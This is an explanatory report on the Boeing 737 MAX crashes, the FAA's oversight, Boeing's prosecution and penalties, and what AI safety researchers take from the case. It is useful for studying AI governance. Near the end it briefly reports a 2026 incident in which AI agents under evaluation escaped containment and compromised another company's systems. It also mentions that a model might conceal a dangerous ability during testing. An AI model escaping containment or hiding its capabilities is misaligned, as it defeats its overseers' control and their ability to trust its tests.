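In 2020, Congress ordered a separate study of TARAM, which the National Academies carried out. The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment* describes the method as producing very precise numbers from subjective judgements. The National Academies made 13 recommendations and were concerned, among other things, about how the FAA handles uncertainty when it uses the results. For the MAX, a range instead of a single figure could have shown the board that the chance of an early crash might be 1 percent or more than 10 percent, depending on an input that no one had measured.

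### The three days after the second crash

On 11 March 2019, the day after the Ethiopian crash, the FAA told other countries that it had no data to draw conclusions from or act on. By 12 March, authorities in China, Australia, Britain, France, Germany, Ireland, Malaysia, Mongolia, Oman and Singapore had grounded the MAX. Airlines in several other countries, including Brazil, India and South Korea, had also grounded it.

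That evening Daniel Elwell, then the FAA's acting head, said the agency's review "provides no basis to order grounding the aircraft". He added that no other authority had given the FAA data that would justify a grounding.

Bahrami told the committee that Boeing called an urgent meeting the following morning. Boeing showed FAA officials overlaid traces of the two flights and reported that a part found in the wreckage showed the flaps had been retracted, as they must be for MCAS to work. The FAA grounded the aircraft that day.

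The Inspector General found that FAA managers had waited for more detailed data before grounding the aircraft and had not overridden internal recommendations, according to AVweb. Some critics had suspected that managers overruled staff who wanted to ground it sooner.

### Who should have to prove what

A needless grounding strands passengers and costs airlines and the manufacturer money, but waiting too long can kill everyone on board another aircraft. A rough calculation shows how much the choice in December depended on how often crews would fail. Suppose a crash kills 190 people and each life is valued at $10 million, for a loss of $1.9 billion. At one crash in 9,600 aircraft-years, the expected loss is about $198,000 per aircraft per year, or $540 a day. An idle airliner costs its owner far more than that. If 1 crew in 2 failed, the expected loss would be $27,000 a day, and grounding would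 be much easier to defend.

The FAA also had options short of grounding. It could have required simulator training on a false MCAS activation, or stopped Boeing from adding aircraft to the fleet until the repair was ready.

A manufacturer has to show that an airliner is safe before regulators approve it. But in March 2019 the FAA wanted evidence that the crashes were linked before it would ground the MAX, while other regulators grounded it because the crashes were similar. The FAA's approach has some merit, because crashes usually have several causes, and a regulator that grounded an aircraft type after every unexplained crash would often ground safe aircraft.

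That argument is weaker for December 2018, because by then the FAA had already found the design unsafe. The only open question was whether warned crews would cope, and it would have been reasonable for the FAA to make Boeing show that they would. If 30 ordinary airline crews had faced the fault in a simulator, with all the alarms sounding, and all had recovered, the FAA could have been about 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 in 10 would fail. To support its own figure of 1 in 100, the FAA would have needed about 300 crews to recover without a failure. Even those results would have been somewhat optimistic, since pilots in a simulator expect trouble. The FAA and Boeing tested airline crews in simulators only later, to evaluate the repaired aircraft.

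## Penalising Boeing and restoring its authority

The Justice Department investigated Boeing for two years after the crashes. On 7 January 2021 it charged the company with one crime, conspiracy to defraud the United States. The same day it agreed to drop the charge if Boeing met certain conditions for three years, an arrangement called a deferred prosecution agreement.

### What Boeing admitted

Boeing admitted that it had deceived the FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group, through two of its technical pilots, about the speeds at which MCAS could operate, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. The Boeing Company*. The group managed pilot training requirements and had let Boeing leave MCAS out of the manual.

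Prosecutors did not charge Boeing with causing the 346 deaths, and the fraud charge did not cover the hazard ratings, the single sensor or the AOA Disagree alert. No rule seems to have required Boeing to describe MCAS in the manual, but deceiving the officials who decided on training was a crime. The hazard ratings would have been harder to prosecute as fraud, because the engineers seem to have believed them. In October 2022, Reed O'Connor, a federal judge in Texas, ruled that the fraud had directly harmed the people killed and that their families had the legal rights of crime victims.

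Boeing agreed to pay just over $2.5 billion:

- $1.77 billion in compensation to airlines;
- $500 million to the families of those who died;
- $243.6 million as a criminal penalty.

Less than 10 percent of the settlement was a penalty, and about 70 percent went to Boeing's airline customers. Boeing took a charge of $743.6 million for it, according to Fox Business' *DOJ fines Boeing over $2.5B to resolve conspiracy fraud charge*. That equals the penalty plus the families' fund, which suggests Boeing had already counted the airline compensation as a cost of the grounding.

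The Justice Department did not require an outside monitor. It thought specific individuals were responsible and the misconduct was not pervasive, according to a summary by PubKGroup. But it also noted that Boeing had been slow to cooperate.

### Forkner's acquittal

Prosecutors also tried Mark Forkner, the technical pilot who had boasted in a message about talking airlines out of simulator training. His main defence was that he was a scapegoat for a wider failure of Boeing's corporate culture. The jury acquitted him in March 2022.

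Boeing had admitted that its technical pilots deceived the FAA, but a jury acquitted the one who stood trial. These results are compatible because the jury had to be sure of one man's guilt beyond reasonable doubt, while Boeing made its admission to avoid a trial. Still, the acquittal makes it harder to treat the case as the work of one or two dishonest employees.

### From breach to dismissal

In May 2024 the Justice Department told the court that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up and enforce a programme to prevent and detect fraud "throughout its operations". That is a much broader failing than the one the department had described in 2021.

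Prosecutors gave Boeing a choice between pleading guilty and going to trial (Fortune, 2024), and in July 2024 Boeing agreed to plead guilty. The terms included an independent monitor, according to JURIST's *Boeing will plead guilty to fraud conspiracy in US criminal case* (2024). O'Connor rejected the deal in December, partly because Boeing could have vetoed the government's choice of monitor. He then set a trial date, but on 29 May 2025 the department signed a non-prosecution agreement with Boeing and asked him to dismiss the charge.

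| Deal | New criminal fine | Outside oversight | Conviction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 agreement | $243.6 million | None | No |
| 2024 plea deal (rejected) | $243.6 million | Independent monitor, subject to Boeing's veto | Yes |
| 2025 agreement | $243.6 million | Consultant chosen by Boeing | No |

The $487.2 million often given as Boeing's 2025 fine includes $243.6 million the company had already paid. The American Bazaar lists the other sums as $444.5 million for a new victims' fund and $445 million for compliance, safety and quality programmes. It also notes that the deal spared a major military contractor a felony conviction. A government that depends on a company's products may find it hard to threaten it convincingly.

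O'Connor granted the dismissal on 6 November 2025, although he found several of the department's reasons weak. *Petition for a Writ of Mandamus Under the Crime Victims' Rights Act* (Burns, Nicholson and colleagues, 2025) reproduces his order. He wrote that prosecutors had first insisted Boeing could not fix its culture without an independent monitor, but now trusted it to do so with a consultant it chose itself. He called the claimed risk of losing at trial "unserious", since Boeing's chief executive and chief legal officer had signed a confession to every element of the crime. He also thought Forkner's acquittal was a poor guide to that risk, because Forkner had blamed the same corporate culture that was at issue in the case against Boeing.

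The department argued that the deal brought the families money without delay and ended a difficult case. Some families supported the deal. O'Connor concluded that precedent did not let him refuse a dismissal just because he disagreed with it. He could refuse only if prosecutors had acted in bad faith, given no real reasons or ignored the victims' rights.

### The families' appeals

Early in 2020 the department had told a representative of the Ethiopian Airlines victims' families that it was not investigating Boeing, which was untrue. It later apologised and blamed an internal miscommunication. In February 2023 O'Connor found that the department had violated the families' right to consultation before the 2021 agreement, but said he had no power to change it. In December 2023 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, ruled that the families' challenge was premature.

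The families tried again after the dismissal. On 31 March, the Fifth Circuit held in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) that their challenge to the 2021 agreement no longer mattered because Boeing's breach had ended the agreement. The court also held that it had no jurisdiction to review whether the dismissal was in the public interest. Paul Cassell, the families' lawyer, complained in *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) that the court had first called the challenge too early and then too late. He has a point, because the court never decided whether a judge can set aside such an agreement.

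The families asked the full court to review the decision in April (Chiem, 2026, *737 Max Families Ask Full 5th Circ. To Weigh DOJ-Boeing Deal*). The court refused in May (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*).

Boeing can still be prosecuted if it breaks the 2025 agreement. The families had argued that too much time had passed to bring the charge again, but the judges held that the department could refile it in that event. For now, the case has ended as the Fifth Circuit feared in 2023, with neither the company nor any executive or employee convicted.

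### The FAA's fines

The FAA can fine a manufacturer without a criminal case. In December 2015, three months before Boeing made MCAS more powerful, the company agreed to pay the agency $12 million to settle several enforcement cases and to improve its internal auditing. Boeing would owe up to $24 million more if it fell short over the next five years. The FAA collected $5.4 million of that in February 2021.

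In 2017, while the settlement was in force, Boeing found that the AOA Disagree alert did not work on most of its aircraft. It kept delivering them without telling the FAA. The threat of another $24 million in penalties evidently did not make it report the fault.

In September 2025 the FAA proposed a still smaller fine of $3.1 million, the most the law allowed, for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. Boeing paid in January 2026, but the payment did not become public until September 2026. Ryan (2026), in *Boeing's $3.1 Million FAA Fine Payment Went Undisclosed*, says the agency had cited hundreds of quality-system violations at Boeing's Renton factory and at a Spirit AeroSystems plant in Wichita that made 737 fuselages. The agency also said that a Boeing employee had pressured an authorized representative to approve an aircraft that did not meet the standards.

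Moody's estimated in 2018 that Boeing made $12 million to $15 million on each MAX. By that estimate, the fine for all these violations was about a quarter of the profit on one aircraft.

### The door plug

One of those violations led to a door plug, a panel that fills an unused emergency exit, blowing out of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in flight on 5 January 2024. Everyone survived. Mechanics at Renton had removed the plug so that workers could make repairs, and the NTSB found that the four bolts meant to secure it were missing. The board also found gaps in Boeing's quality assurance and ineffective FAA oversight of the company's procedures for removing and refitting parts, according to Focal News' *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit* (2026).

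The 2021 agreement with prosecutors had two days left to run when the door plug blew out. The agreement was meant to prevent fraud, so the missing bolts are weak evidence that it failed. The Justice Department's own finding that Boeing breached it is better evidence. The 2015 settlement is a fairer comparison because it covered how Boeing checked its work, and the NTSB's report suggests that weaknesses in those checks remained eight years later.

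The pressure on the authorized representative is the closest match to what went wrong before the crashes. Congress outlawed such interference in 2020, and the FAA says it happened again within about three years. This doesn't show how Boeing would have behaved without penalties, and the FAA was bound to find more violations after the blowout because it looked much harder.

The FAA was slow to audit Boeing's production. The chair of the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) had written to the agency in January 2023, but it began a special audit only after the blowout, when she wrote again. The six-week audit found "multiple instances" in which Boeing and Spirit had broken quality-control requirements, according to a New York Times report carried by the Oman Observer. *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024), published by the Transportation Department's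 Inspector General in October 2024, concluded that those processes were not effective.

### Limiting output

After the blowout, the FAA limited Boeing to building 38 MAX aircraft a month. Ryan writes that the agency lifted this cap in October 2025, but the FAA seems to have raised it in steps. Funk (2026) reports in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* that the limit reached 47 a month by summer 2026.

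At Moody's lower figure, the difference between the two limits was worth:

(47 − 38) × $12 million = $108 million a month

At that rate Boeing would lose more than the $3.1 million fine in a single day. But the cap probably cost it much less in 2024, when investigations and a strike of almost eight weeks kept output well below 38 a month anyway, according to Value the Markets' *FAA restores Boeing's ability to certify Max jets for flight*. In November 2026 Boeing was still struggling to raise output from 42 aircraft a month to 47, partly because of delays in its wing shop.

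Unlike a fine, a cap also reduces the reason to rush. If a factory may build only 38 aircraft, its managers gain nothing by skipping a check to finish a 39th.

### When a penalty outweighs the gain

In the simplest model of deterrence, a company that cares only about money obeys a rule when the expected penalty is larger than the gain from breaking it:

chance of being caught × penalty > gain

Suppose a manufacturer can save $5 million by delivering a batch of aircraft on time instead of stopping to repeat a doubtful inspection, and the regulator catches 1 in 10 such violations. Both figures are invented, but the penalties come from the Boeing case.

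| Penalty | Cost if caught | Expected cost | Chance of being caught needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAA fine | $3.1 million | $310,000 | Even certainty is not enough |
| One month at 38 aircraft instead of 47 | $108 million | $10.8 million | 4.6 percent |
| Criminal fine | $243.6 million | $24.4 million | 2.1 percent |

Better inspections would not make this violation unprofitable. Even if the FAA caught every case, the manufacturer would still gain $1.9 million after paying the maximum penalty of $3.1 million.

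The figure for the cap assumes the manufacturer permanently loses the profit on nine aircraft. If it delivers them later and loses only a tenth of that profit, a one-month cap costs it $10.8 million, and the regulator would have to catch nearly half of all violations. A longer cap costs more, and the regulator can keep it in place until the factory improves.

The criminal fine was slow, though it looks like the strongest deterrent in the table. Boeing agreed to pay the first one more than four years after the charged conduct began, and by then the MAX's programme manager, its chief engineer and Forkner had all moved to other jobs. A limit on output, by contrast, affects the people currently running the factory.

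The model applies best to violations that someone knows about, such as delivering aircraft without a working alert or pressing a representative to sign. It explains little about MCAS's hazard rating, because Boeing's engineers did not think they were breaking a rule, so a larger fine would have given them no obvious reason to act differently. The prospect of a crash, which would cost far more than any of these fines, did not make Boeing question its assumption about pilots either.

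### Penalties and reporting

Heavy penalties can also make a company less likely to report its own mistakes. Suppose it finds a violation that carries a $50 million fine, and the regulator has a 1 in 10 chance of discovering it independently. Keeping quiet costs $5 million on average. A company that cares only about money will report the violation only if doing so costs less than $5 million, so the regulator would have to cut the fine by more than 90 percent for companies that report themselves.

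Doubling the fine doesn't change this. A company that keeps quiet then pays $10 million on average, while one that reports without a discount pays $100 million. The discount always has to be larger than the chance of escaping detection, so a regulator that rarely finds violations has to waive almost the entire fine for those that companies report.

A limit on output creates a similar problem for employees, who might hesitate to report a defect if doing so could lead to a tighter limit and layoffs. In November 2026 Boeing was preparing to cut about 2,500 jobs because production was rising more slowly than planned. The cap did not cause those cuts, but they show that workers can suffer when output falls short. The 2024 expert panel had already found that many Boeing employees did not believe the company's reporting system was anonymous.

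This is a good argument for treating prompt reports leniently, but not for small fines in every case. Boeing did not report the missing alert in 2017, so it had not earned leniency. Penalties for concealment can be heavy without discouraging honest reports, as long as the regulator finds enough of what companies conceal and is willing to act. Senator Charles Grassley (2024) quoted an earlier finding that FAA managers were often reluctant to support the enforcement actions their inspectors requested.

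### Returning the certificates

The FAA also took away Boeing's right to issue airworthiness certificates for new MAX aircraft in 2019 and for new 787s in 2022, when it was concerned about production quality.

The FAA began to return Boeing's right to issue certificates on 29 September 2025, with Boeing and FAA inspectors issuing them in alternate weeks. The FAA (2025) said this would free its inspectors to watch critical stages of assembly and to check that Boeing's staff could report safety problems without fear of retribution. But earlier that month it had proposed the $3.1 million fine, partly because Boeing had allegedly pressured one of the representatives who do this approval work to approve an aircraft.

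On 20 July 2026 Boeing regained the right to issue airworthiness certificates for all 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. Boeing and the FAA had issued them in alternating weeks for eight months, with comparable findings, according to the FAA (2026). This was a sensible test, and the FAA had not run anything like it on pilots' reactions before approving the MAX. But Boeing knew it was being compared with the FAA and had a strong reason to be careful, so the test doesn't show whether its inspectors will be as strict when deliveries are late. The FAA could find out by continuing to inspect some finished aircraft at random and publishing the results.

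The door-plug accident gives some support to the FAA's decision. Boeing had no right to issue certificates for the MAX in 2023, so the FAA itself must have certified the Alaska Airlines aircraft with its bolts missing. Bolts behind a cabin wall are hard to see on a finished aircraft, so an inspector would have had a better chance of noticing they were missing by being on the factory floor when mechanics refitted the plug.

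Issuing certificates for finished aircraft is also separate from approving designs, and the MAX's fatal flaw passed through design approval. The FAA approved the MAX 7 in August 2026 and says it carried out or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments, human factors and crew alerting. That work did not return to Boeing when the company regained the authority to issue certificates.

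Some critics doubt that Boeing has reformed its culture enough. The company's work to improve factory quality and regain regulators' trust is crucial to raising production and improving its finances, according to Claims Journal's *FAA Letting Boeing Resume Clearing 737, 787 Jets to Fly* (2026).

On 20 November 2026 the Inspector General announced an audit of how the FAA oversees aircraft manufacturers and their suppliers, in the United States and abroad. The office cited the door-plug accident and its own 2024 report, which found that FAA inspectors did not make sure suppliers carried out the checks that show they can make a part to its design. The German news site airliners.de reports in *US-Verkehrsministerium lässt FAA-Aufsicht über Boeing untersuchen* that the auditors will look at the FAA's recently revised method for assessing risk in its oversight of manufacturers. They will also examine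 how the FAA checks the systems manufacturers use to monitor their suppliers' quality. The office last audited the FAA's oversight of suppliers in 2008.

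## What AI researchers take from the case and where the comparison fails

AI researchers were citing the crashes before the MAX returned to service. In January 2020, ten months after the second crash, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* used Boeing's delegated authority to argue for independent private regulators overseen by a government agency. In its example, aircraft manufacturers spin out a company that has to guarantee that new aircraft are safe and that typical pilots can learn to fly them "within a day of study". Such a company would have had a reason to test ordinary pilots on MCAS, which Boeing did only after the crashes. But a day of study is close to Boeing's own goal of training without a simulator, so the company might have faced the same pressure to play down what was new.

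### The lessons they draw

Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, applies seven lessons from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson to AI. Her field, system safety, studies how accidents arise from the whole system of people, machines and institutions, not just from one broken part. Dobbe uses the MAX to illustrate the last lesson, that blame gets in the way of learning. He concludes that a company can have a poor safety culture even in an industry known for a good one.

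Barkett and colleagues name four mechanisms that lead organisations to accept growing danger and argue that all four operate in the leading AI companies.

| Mechanism | How it works | What investigators found about the MAX | The AI counterpart, according to Barkett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | Safety work looks like delay, until people urging caution have to prove the danger | Boeing made training without a simulator a design goal | A few companies race one another, and the United States races China |
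| False assurance from past success | People take the absence of disaster as evidence of safety | Little evidence for MCAS, which had carried passengers for only 17 months | A model passes its tests and causes no visible disaster, which makes stricter tests harder to argue for |
| Structural secrecy | The division of labour keeps warnings from the people who need them | FAA test pilots knew about the MCAS redesign, but two other FAA offices did not | Safety researchers' concerns may not reach those who decide on a release |
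| Eroding oversight | The regulator and the company come to work as partners | The FAA delegated 32 percent of the MAX's certification tasks in 2013 and 87 percent by late 2016 | Companies write, carry out and enforce their own safety policies |

The MAX fits three of the four well. Barkett and colleagues use it mainly to illustrate the last, and use the space shuttle Challenger to illustrate false assurance. They think AI companies are in a worse position than Boeing, which had five decades of experience with the 737, because none of these companies is much more than a decade old.

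Kroll and colleagues list the MAX under "Incentives" among the lessons AI developers have yet to learn from past disasters. They see a similar problem in AI companies that reward staff for releases and growth but give safety reviewers no veto. They also warn of symbolic compliance, in which a company adopts codes and paperwork that look like safety work but change little about what it builds. Boeing's hazard analysis had some of the same effect, although its engineers seem to have believed their ratings.

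The MAX would fit at least as well under another of the paper's headings, "Kick the Can", which covers designers who leave a hard problem to the operator, who then takes the blame when something goes wrong. Boeing did this when it counted on pilots to correct a fault in software they had never heard of. An AI company does something similar if it relies on a human reviewer to catch a model's mistakes without telling the reviewer how the model tends to fail.

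The most detailed proposal, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), calls for outside auditors to check the safety claims of companies that build the most capable AI. It cites the MAX as a warning against letting a company certify its own work, and against relying on regulators who lack the expertise to question that work. Because governments struggle to match private salaries, the paper recommends that private firms do the audits under public oversight.

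An outside auditor might not have caught the flaw in MCAS. FAA staff who reviewed the paperwork after the Lion Air crash concluded that an independent reviewer could not have understood the system from Boeing's safety assessment. The auditors that Brundage and colleagues propose could also interview staff and read internal messages, which partly addresses this problem. An auditor with that access might have found the 2015 email about relying on a single sensor, or the six documents that recorded a test pilot's slow reaction.

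How to pay auditors is a harder problem. In the Gujarat pollution trial, factories chose and paid their own outside auditors, who often filed false reports. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this danger, noting that the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. They call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

Some writers take only a technical lesson from the case. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that a decision affecting safety "must never rest on one unvalidated feed". That is sound advice, and following it would probably have prevented both crashes. But at least one Boeing employee had already asked about relying on one sensor, so it also matters why the question did not lead to a change.

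### Could the pilots override MCAS?

Barkett and colleagues write that the pilots of both flights "were unable to override the system before impact". This is wrong, or at least misleading. According to a document published by the Senate Commerce Committee, pilots could stop or reverse an MCAS command at any time with their trim switches, though MCAS could then issue another. The Lion Air crew did so repeatedly for several minutes. They never used the cutout switches, which would have stopped MCAS altogether.

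The Ethiopian crew did use the cutout switches, which stopped MCAS but also disabled the electric trim. That left them only the hand-turned wheel to reverse the trim MCAS had already applied. According to AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, the voice recording suggests that the pilots unfolded the wheel's handles about half a minute after cutting the power. Both strained to turn the wheel and remarked that it was not working. They later turned the electric trim back on, which also reactivated MCAS.

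The difference matters for AI because the aircraft already had the off switch that the mistaken version suggests it needed. The Lion Air crew did not know about the software they needed to switch off, and the Ethiopian crew lost the easiest means of undoing the software's effects when they switched it off. Someone designing a way to shut down an AI system would have to consider whether the operator will recognise when to use it and whether the operator can still reverse what the system has done.

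### Other errors in the retellings

Dobbe attributes the crashes to the aircraft's "calibration algorithm" and to skipped checks on how the new engines would affect the autopilot. MCAS was neither a calibration algorithm nor part of the autopilot, and it worked only when the autopilot was off. Kroll and colleagues note that people make poor backups for automation because they stop paying attention when they are not in control. This well-known danger does not fit the MAX case because, with the autopilot off, the pilots were flying by hand and paying attention, but they did not know what was counteracting their inputs.

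*Alignment, Agency and Autonomy in Frontier AI* (2025) stretches the comparison further by treating MCAS as a failure of AI autonomy. It criticises the software for having "No Adaptive Learning" and recommends that critical systems learn from their errors in real time. MCAS followed fixed rules, but its inability to learn was not what made it dangerous. The repair made it more predictable by limiting when and how often it could act. Software that changed its own behaviour in flight would have been harder for pilots to understand and for the FAA to approve. But the paper is right that MCAS needed a second sensor and that people should be able to intervene without the software resisting them.

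The other errors are smaller. Kroll and colleagues say that Boeing told regulators MCAS's success on a military tanker was sufficient evidence, and that Boeing did not tell pilots how the MAX version differed. The two versions did differ, but Boeing's hazard analysis depended mainly on assumptions about how pilots would react. Boeing also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, which is worse than failing to explain the differences. Brundage and colleagues repeat the doubtful 96 percent figure and apply it to the aircraft's parts.

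None of these mistakes overturns a paper's main argument. Some of them, though, make MCAS look more like modern AI than it was.

### Rule-breaking or rule-following

Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House committee, said the aircraft "was compliant and not safe" (quoted in Fortune, 2020). He concluded that the regulatory system was inadequate and wanted new legislation. In the common version of the story, the remedy is also stricter rules, but the problem is that Boeing ignored safety standards to save money.

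Barkett and colleagues are more doubtful about new rules. They argue that normalisation of deviance works through rule-following: people complete every required step, and through those steps come to approve something dangerous. Adding requirements is therefore unlikely to be enough on its own.

MCAS's hazard rating supports this argument, because another form would not have corrected the hazard class Boeing had chosen. But the argument does not cover the whole case. Enforcement was the problem when Boeing broke a rule by continuing to deliver aircraft without a working AOA Disagree alert, and when it deceived the FAA about MCAS, a crime it admitted. In other places a rule was missing, and adding one could have helped. For example, no regulation specifically required Boeing to tell the FAA about its test pilot's slow reaction.

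Whether a new rule helps seems to depend largely on who decides when it applies. The ban on single faults that cause a catastrophe applied only if Boeing rated the failure catastrophic. If the FAA had instead forbidden any automatic system to move the stabiliser based on one sensor's reading, Boeing could not have avoided the rule by choosing a milder rating. Such a rule would also forbid some harmless designs, but it would not depend on the judgement that went wrong.

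Barkett and colleagues also propose rules. They would require a company to answer each safety objection in writing and refer it to someone other than the managers under pressure to ship. They would also require positive evidence of safety before each wider release, so that nobody has to prove danger to stop one. They therefore disagree with DeFazio mostly about which rules would work.

Their account of Boeing is less consistent. They say that deviance can become normal without anyone acting in bad faith, but also that Boeing's engineers "knew the risks" and that the company's culture overrode their concerns. The second description fits the training goal and the rejected airspeed system better than it fits MCAS, because the people who reviewed its repeated activation in 2016 wrongly believed that pilots would cope.

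### Where aircraft and AI differ

Normalisation of deviance requires an established norm. Aviation had one for MCAS, a limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, and investigators could show how Boeing's analysis had gone wrong. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), AI companies lack clear methods for defining an acceptable level of risk or linking it to what a model can do. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the safety policies of twelve AI companies against criteria taken partly from aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent, and every company scored below 25 percent on stating how much risk it would accept. The researchers add that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

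An AI company can drift toward less safe practices without breaking any standard, because its current practice is the standard. In the terms used for the MAX, AI has more missing rules and fewer rules that a company could satisfy on paper. This difference weakens the comparison, but it is hardly reassuring, because Boeing had mature standards and still got the hazard rating for MCAS wrong.

AI failures are also harder to measure. An engineer can count how often a sensor fails and calculate how far MCAS will move the stabiliser in four seconds. There is no similar calculation for how often a general-purpose model will give dangerous help, since that depends on who uses it and for what. Stelling and colleagues also warn that a model might conceal a dangerous ability during testing, which a faulty angle-of-attack sensor does not do. But the most important number in the MAX case was the share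 of pilots who would react in time, and Boeing could have measured that much better than it did.

Approval also lasts longer for an aircraft than for an AI model. Boeing needed the FAA's agreement to change an approved design, whereas AI companies often update a model after release. Brundage and colleagues expect some AI audit findings to become misleading within days or weeks. MCAS had a smaller version of this problem, because Boeing analysed Revision C of its requirements but the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. Kroll and colleagues name flight control as one of the few fields where engineers carefully trace software back to its requirements. If this tracing could fail at Boeing, it will probably be harder at companies that change their software much more often.

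When an airliner crashes, a public body that did not build it reads the recorders and publishes a report. AI has no established equivalent. Barkett and colleagues cite a July 2026 incident in which AI agents under evaluation escaped containment and compromised another company's live systems, and their source is a report by OpenAI, which was running the evaluation. They recommend an independent investigator modelled on the NTSB, along with anonymous reporting of near misses. The MAX case shows the value and limits of such a body, because the NTSB explained clearly why Boeing's assumptions about pilots were weak, but only after people had died. The FAA could ground the fleet in a day, but once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can copy them and no regulator can recall every copy.

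Kroll and colleagues reject the idea that AI is too new for older safety methods, pointing out that large internet companies already use one such method. Engineers agree in advance on an "error budget", the amount of failure a service may have in a given period. If the service exceeds it, the company delays new features. Managers can overrule the engineers, but the process makes this deliberately difficult and they have to explain it afterwards. This is good evidence that software companies can set a safety limit and delay a launch because of it. But downtime is easy to count and directly costs the company money. Many of the harms people fear from AI would fall on others, and Kroll and colleagues accept that preventing those harms requires outside pressure, such as regulation.

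AI companies also talk about danger far more openly than Boeing did. Many employ large safety teams and publish research on how their systems might fail, and OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models. Former OpenAI employees such as Daniel Kokotajlo and Jan Leike have explained publicly why they left. Most airline pilots flying the MAX did not learn that MCAS existed until after the first crash. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge this difference but argue that awareness does not protect a company whose structure stays the same, though they admit that this is hard to prove.

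### Testing the theory on policy revisions

Barkett and colleagues say they have no "smoking gun" of normalisation. Safety researchers have left AI companies, and the companies have revised their safety policies. Both are consistent with normalisation, but also with organisations learning under difficult conditions. The full evidence usually appears only after a disaster.

They propose a way to tell sooner whether companies are learning or danger is becoming normal. Learning should show up as policy changes that follow new safety findings and make the thresholds for action clearer or stricter. Danger becoming normal should show up as changes that follow competitors' moves and make the wording more permissive, with more room to relax a commitment because a rival has done so.

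*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compares successive versions of AI companies' safety policies, covering twelve revisions by seven companies. Of 306 significant changes to existing commitments, 230 (75 percent) weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. For example, Google DeepMind had defined one threshold as AI speeding up research substantially, "e.g. 2x", compared with 2020–2024. The new version dropped the number and referred only to "historical rates".

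That result favours normalisation, but less strongly than it seems. It leaves out 173 new commitments. If each of those counts as a strengthening, the share of changes that weakened a policy falls to:

230 / (306 + 173) = 48 percent

Counting commitments also gives minor and major promises equal weight. Zhu developed the coding rules and settled disputed cases himself, with help from Claude models made by Anthropic, whose policy was one of those studied. No other person coded the changes independently.

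When companies published accounts of their revisions, they failed to clearly identify 70 percent of the weakenings, compared with 52 percent of the strengthenings. Zhu thinks structural secrecy could explain why the accounts are incomplete, but not why companies leave out the unflattering changes more often. That pattern fits organisations that make their practices look better to outsiders than they are. Zhu does not claim that anyone did this on purpose.

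Nobody can settle the question from the direction of the changes alone, because a company may loosen a rule after learning that it was useless. The test also needs their timing, which Zhu did not compare with rivals' releases or safety findings. Doing so would be difficult because AI companies release models so often. Suppose a rival releases a major model every three weeks on average, at random times. That figure is invented. The chance that at least one release falls in the 30 days before any given revision is:

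1 − e^(−30/21) = 76 percent

About nine of the twelve revisions would be expected to follow a rival's release within a month even if competition had nothing to do with them, and there is about a 4 percent chance that all twelve would. A shorter window would produce fewer coincidences, but it would also miss real reactions, because a company may take months to draft a policy.

The wording of the revisions may be more informative than their dates. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry. This is close to what Barkett and colleagues expect if danger is becoming normal. Barkett and colleagues also suggest comparing the revisions with the accounts of employees who resigned, though people who leave in protest are likely to be more critical than those who stay.

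The MAX case shows a weakness in the timing test, which would count the most dangerous change in the programme as learning. Boeing made MCAS more powerful in March 2016 because test pilots had found that the aircraft handled poorly near a stall, so the change followed a safety finding rather than a move by Airbus. Researchers who apply the test to AI companies should therefore also check whether a company reassessed the risk after changing its policy, which Boeing failed to do after changing MCAS.

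## Judging whether an AI deployment's safety rules are enforced

Anyone approving or auditing an AI system can ask eight questions, each based on a stage at which the 737 MAX's safeguards failed or came under strain. For each question, the table gives the evidence that would settle it and an answer that completes the paperwork without showing that the system is safe.

| Question | Evidence that settles it | A paper answer |
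|---|---|---|
| Which rules apply after an update? | A dated list of the rules the current version must meet, with the reason for each exemption | "Equivalent to the approved version" |
| Who rated the hazard, and did they redo it when the system changed? | A rating of the version now in use, challenged by someone outside the project | A rating signed before the last big change |
| Did anyone test the human supervisor's response? | Trials with ordinary users, at normal workload, on errors they did not expect | "A human makes the final decision" |
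| What must the operator disclose? | The reports it filed, compared with the raw logs | A report that is accurate but leaves out the worst event |
| Who pays the checker, and who can overrule them? | Contracts, and a record of objections and what happened to them | An organisation chart |
| What does the release schedule reward? | Bonus terms, contract milestones and past launches delayed for safety | "Safety is our first priority" |
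| What stops the system after a first failure? | A written trigger, a named person with the power to act and a rehearsed shutdown | "We monitor it continuously" |
| What does a breach cost? | Penalties collected, compared with the gain | The maximum fine in the statute |

### The FAA's own AI tool

On 21 September 2026, the FAA began using an AI tool called SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories) in air traffic management around Washington's three main airports. SMART combines about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths and controller staffing, to predict congestion. In *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*, Ryan (2026) reports that FAA specialists in Washington study the output and send recommendations to a command centre in Virginia, which forwards them to individual facilities. Managers there decide whether to use the recommendations,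 and controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

On 9 October more than two dozen lawmakers asked the FAA to pause its new AI-driven air traffic tool and answer a long list of questions. Four days later, 23 Democrats on the House transportation committee asked Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), to review it (Johnsson, 2026, *Democratic lawmakers take aim at FAA’s new AI-driven air traffic tool*). They worried that it might "hallucinate safety-critical information".

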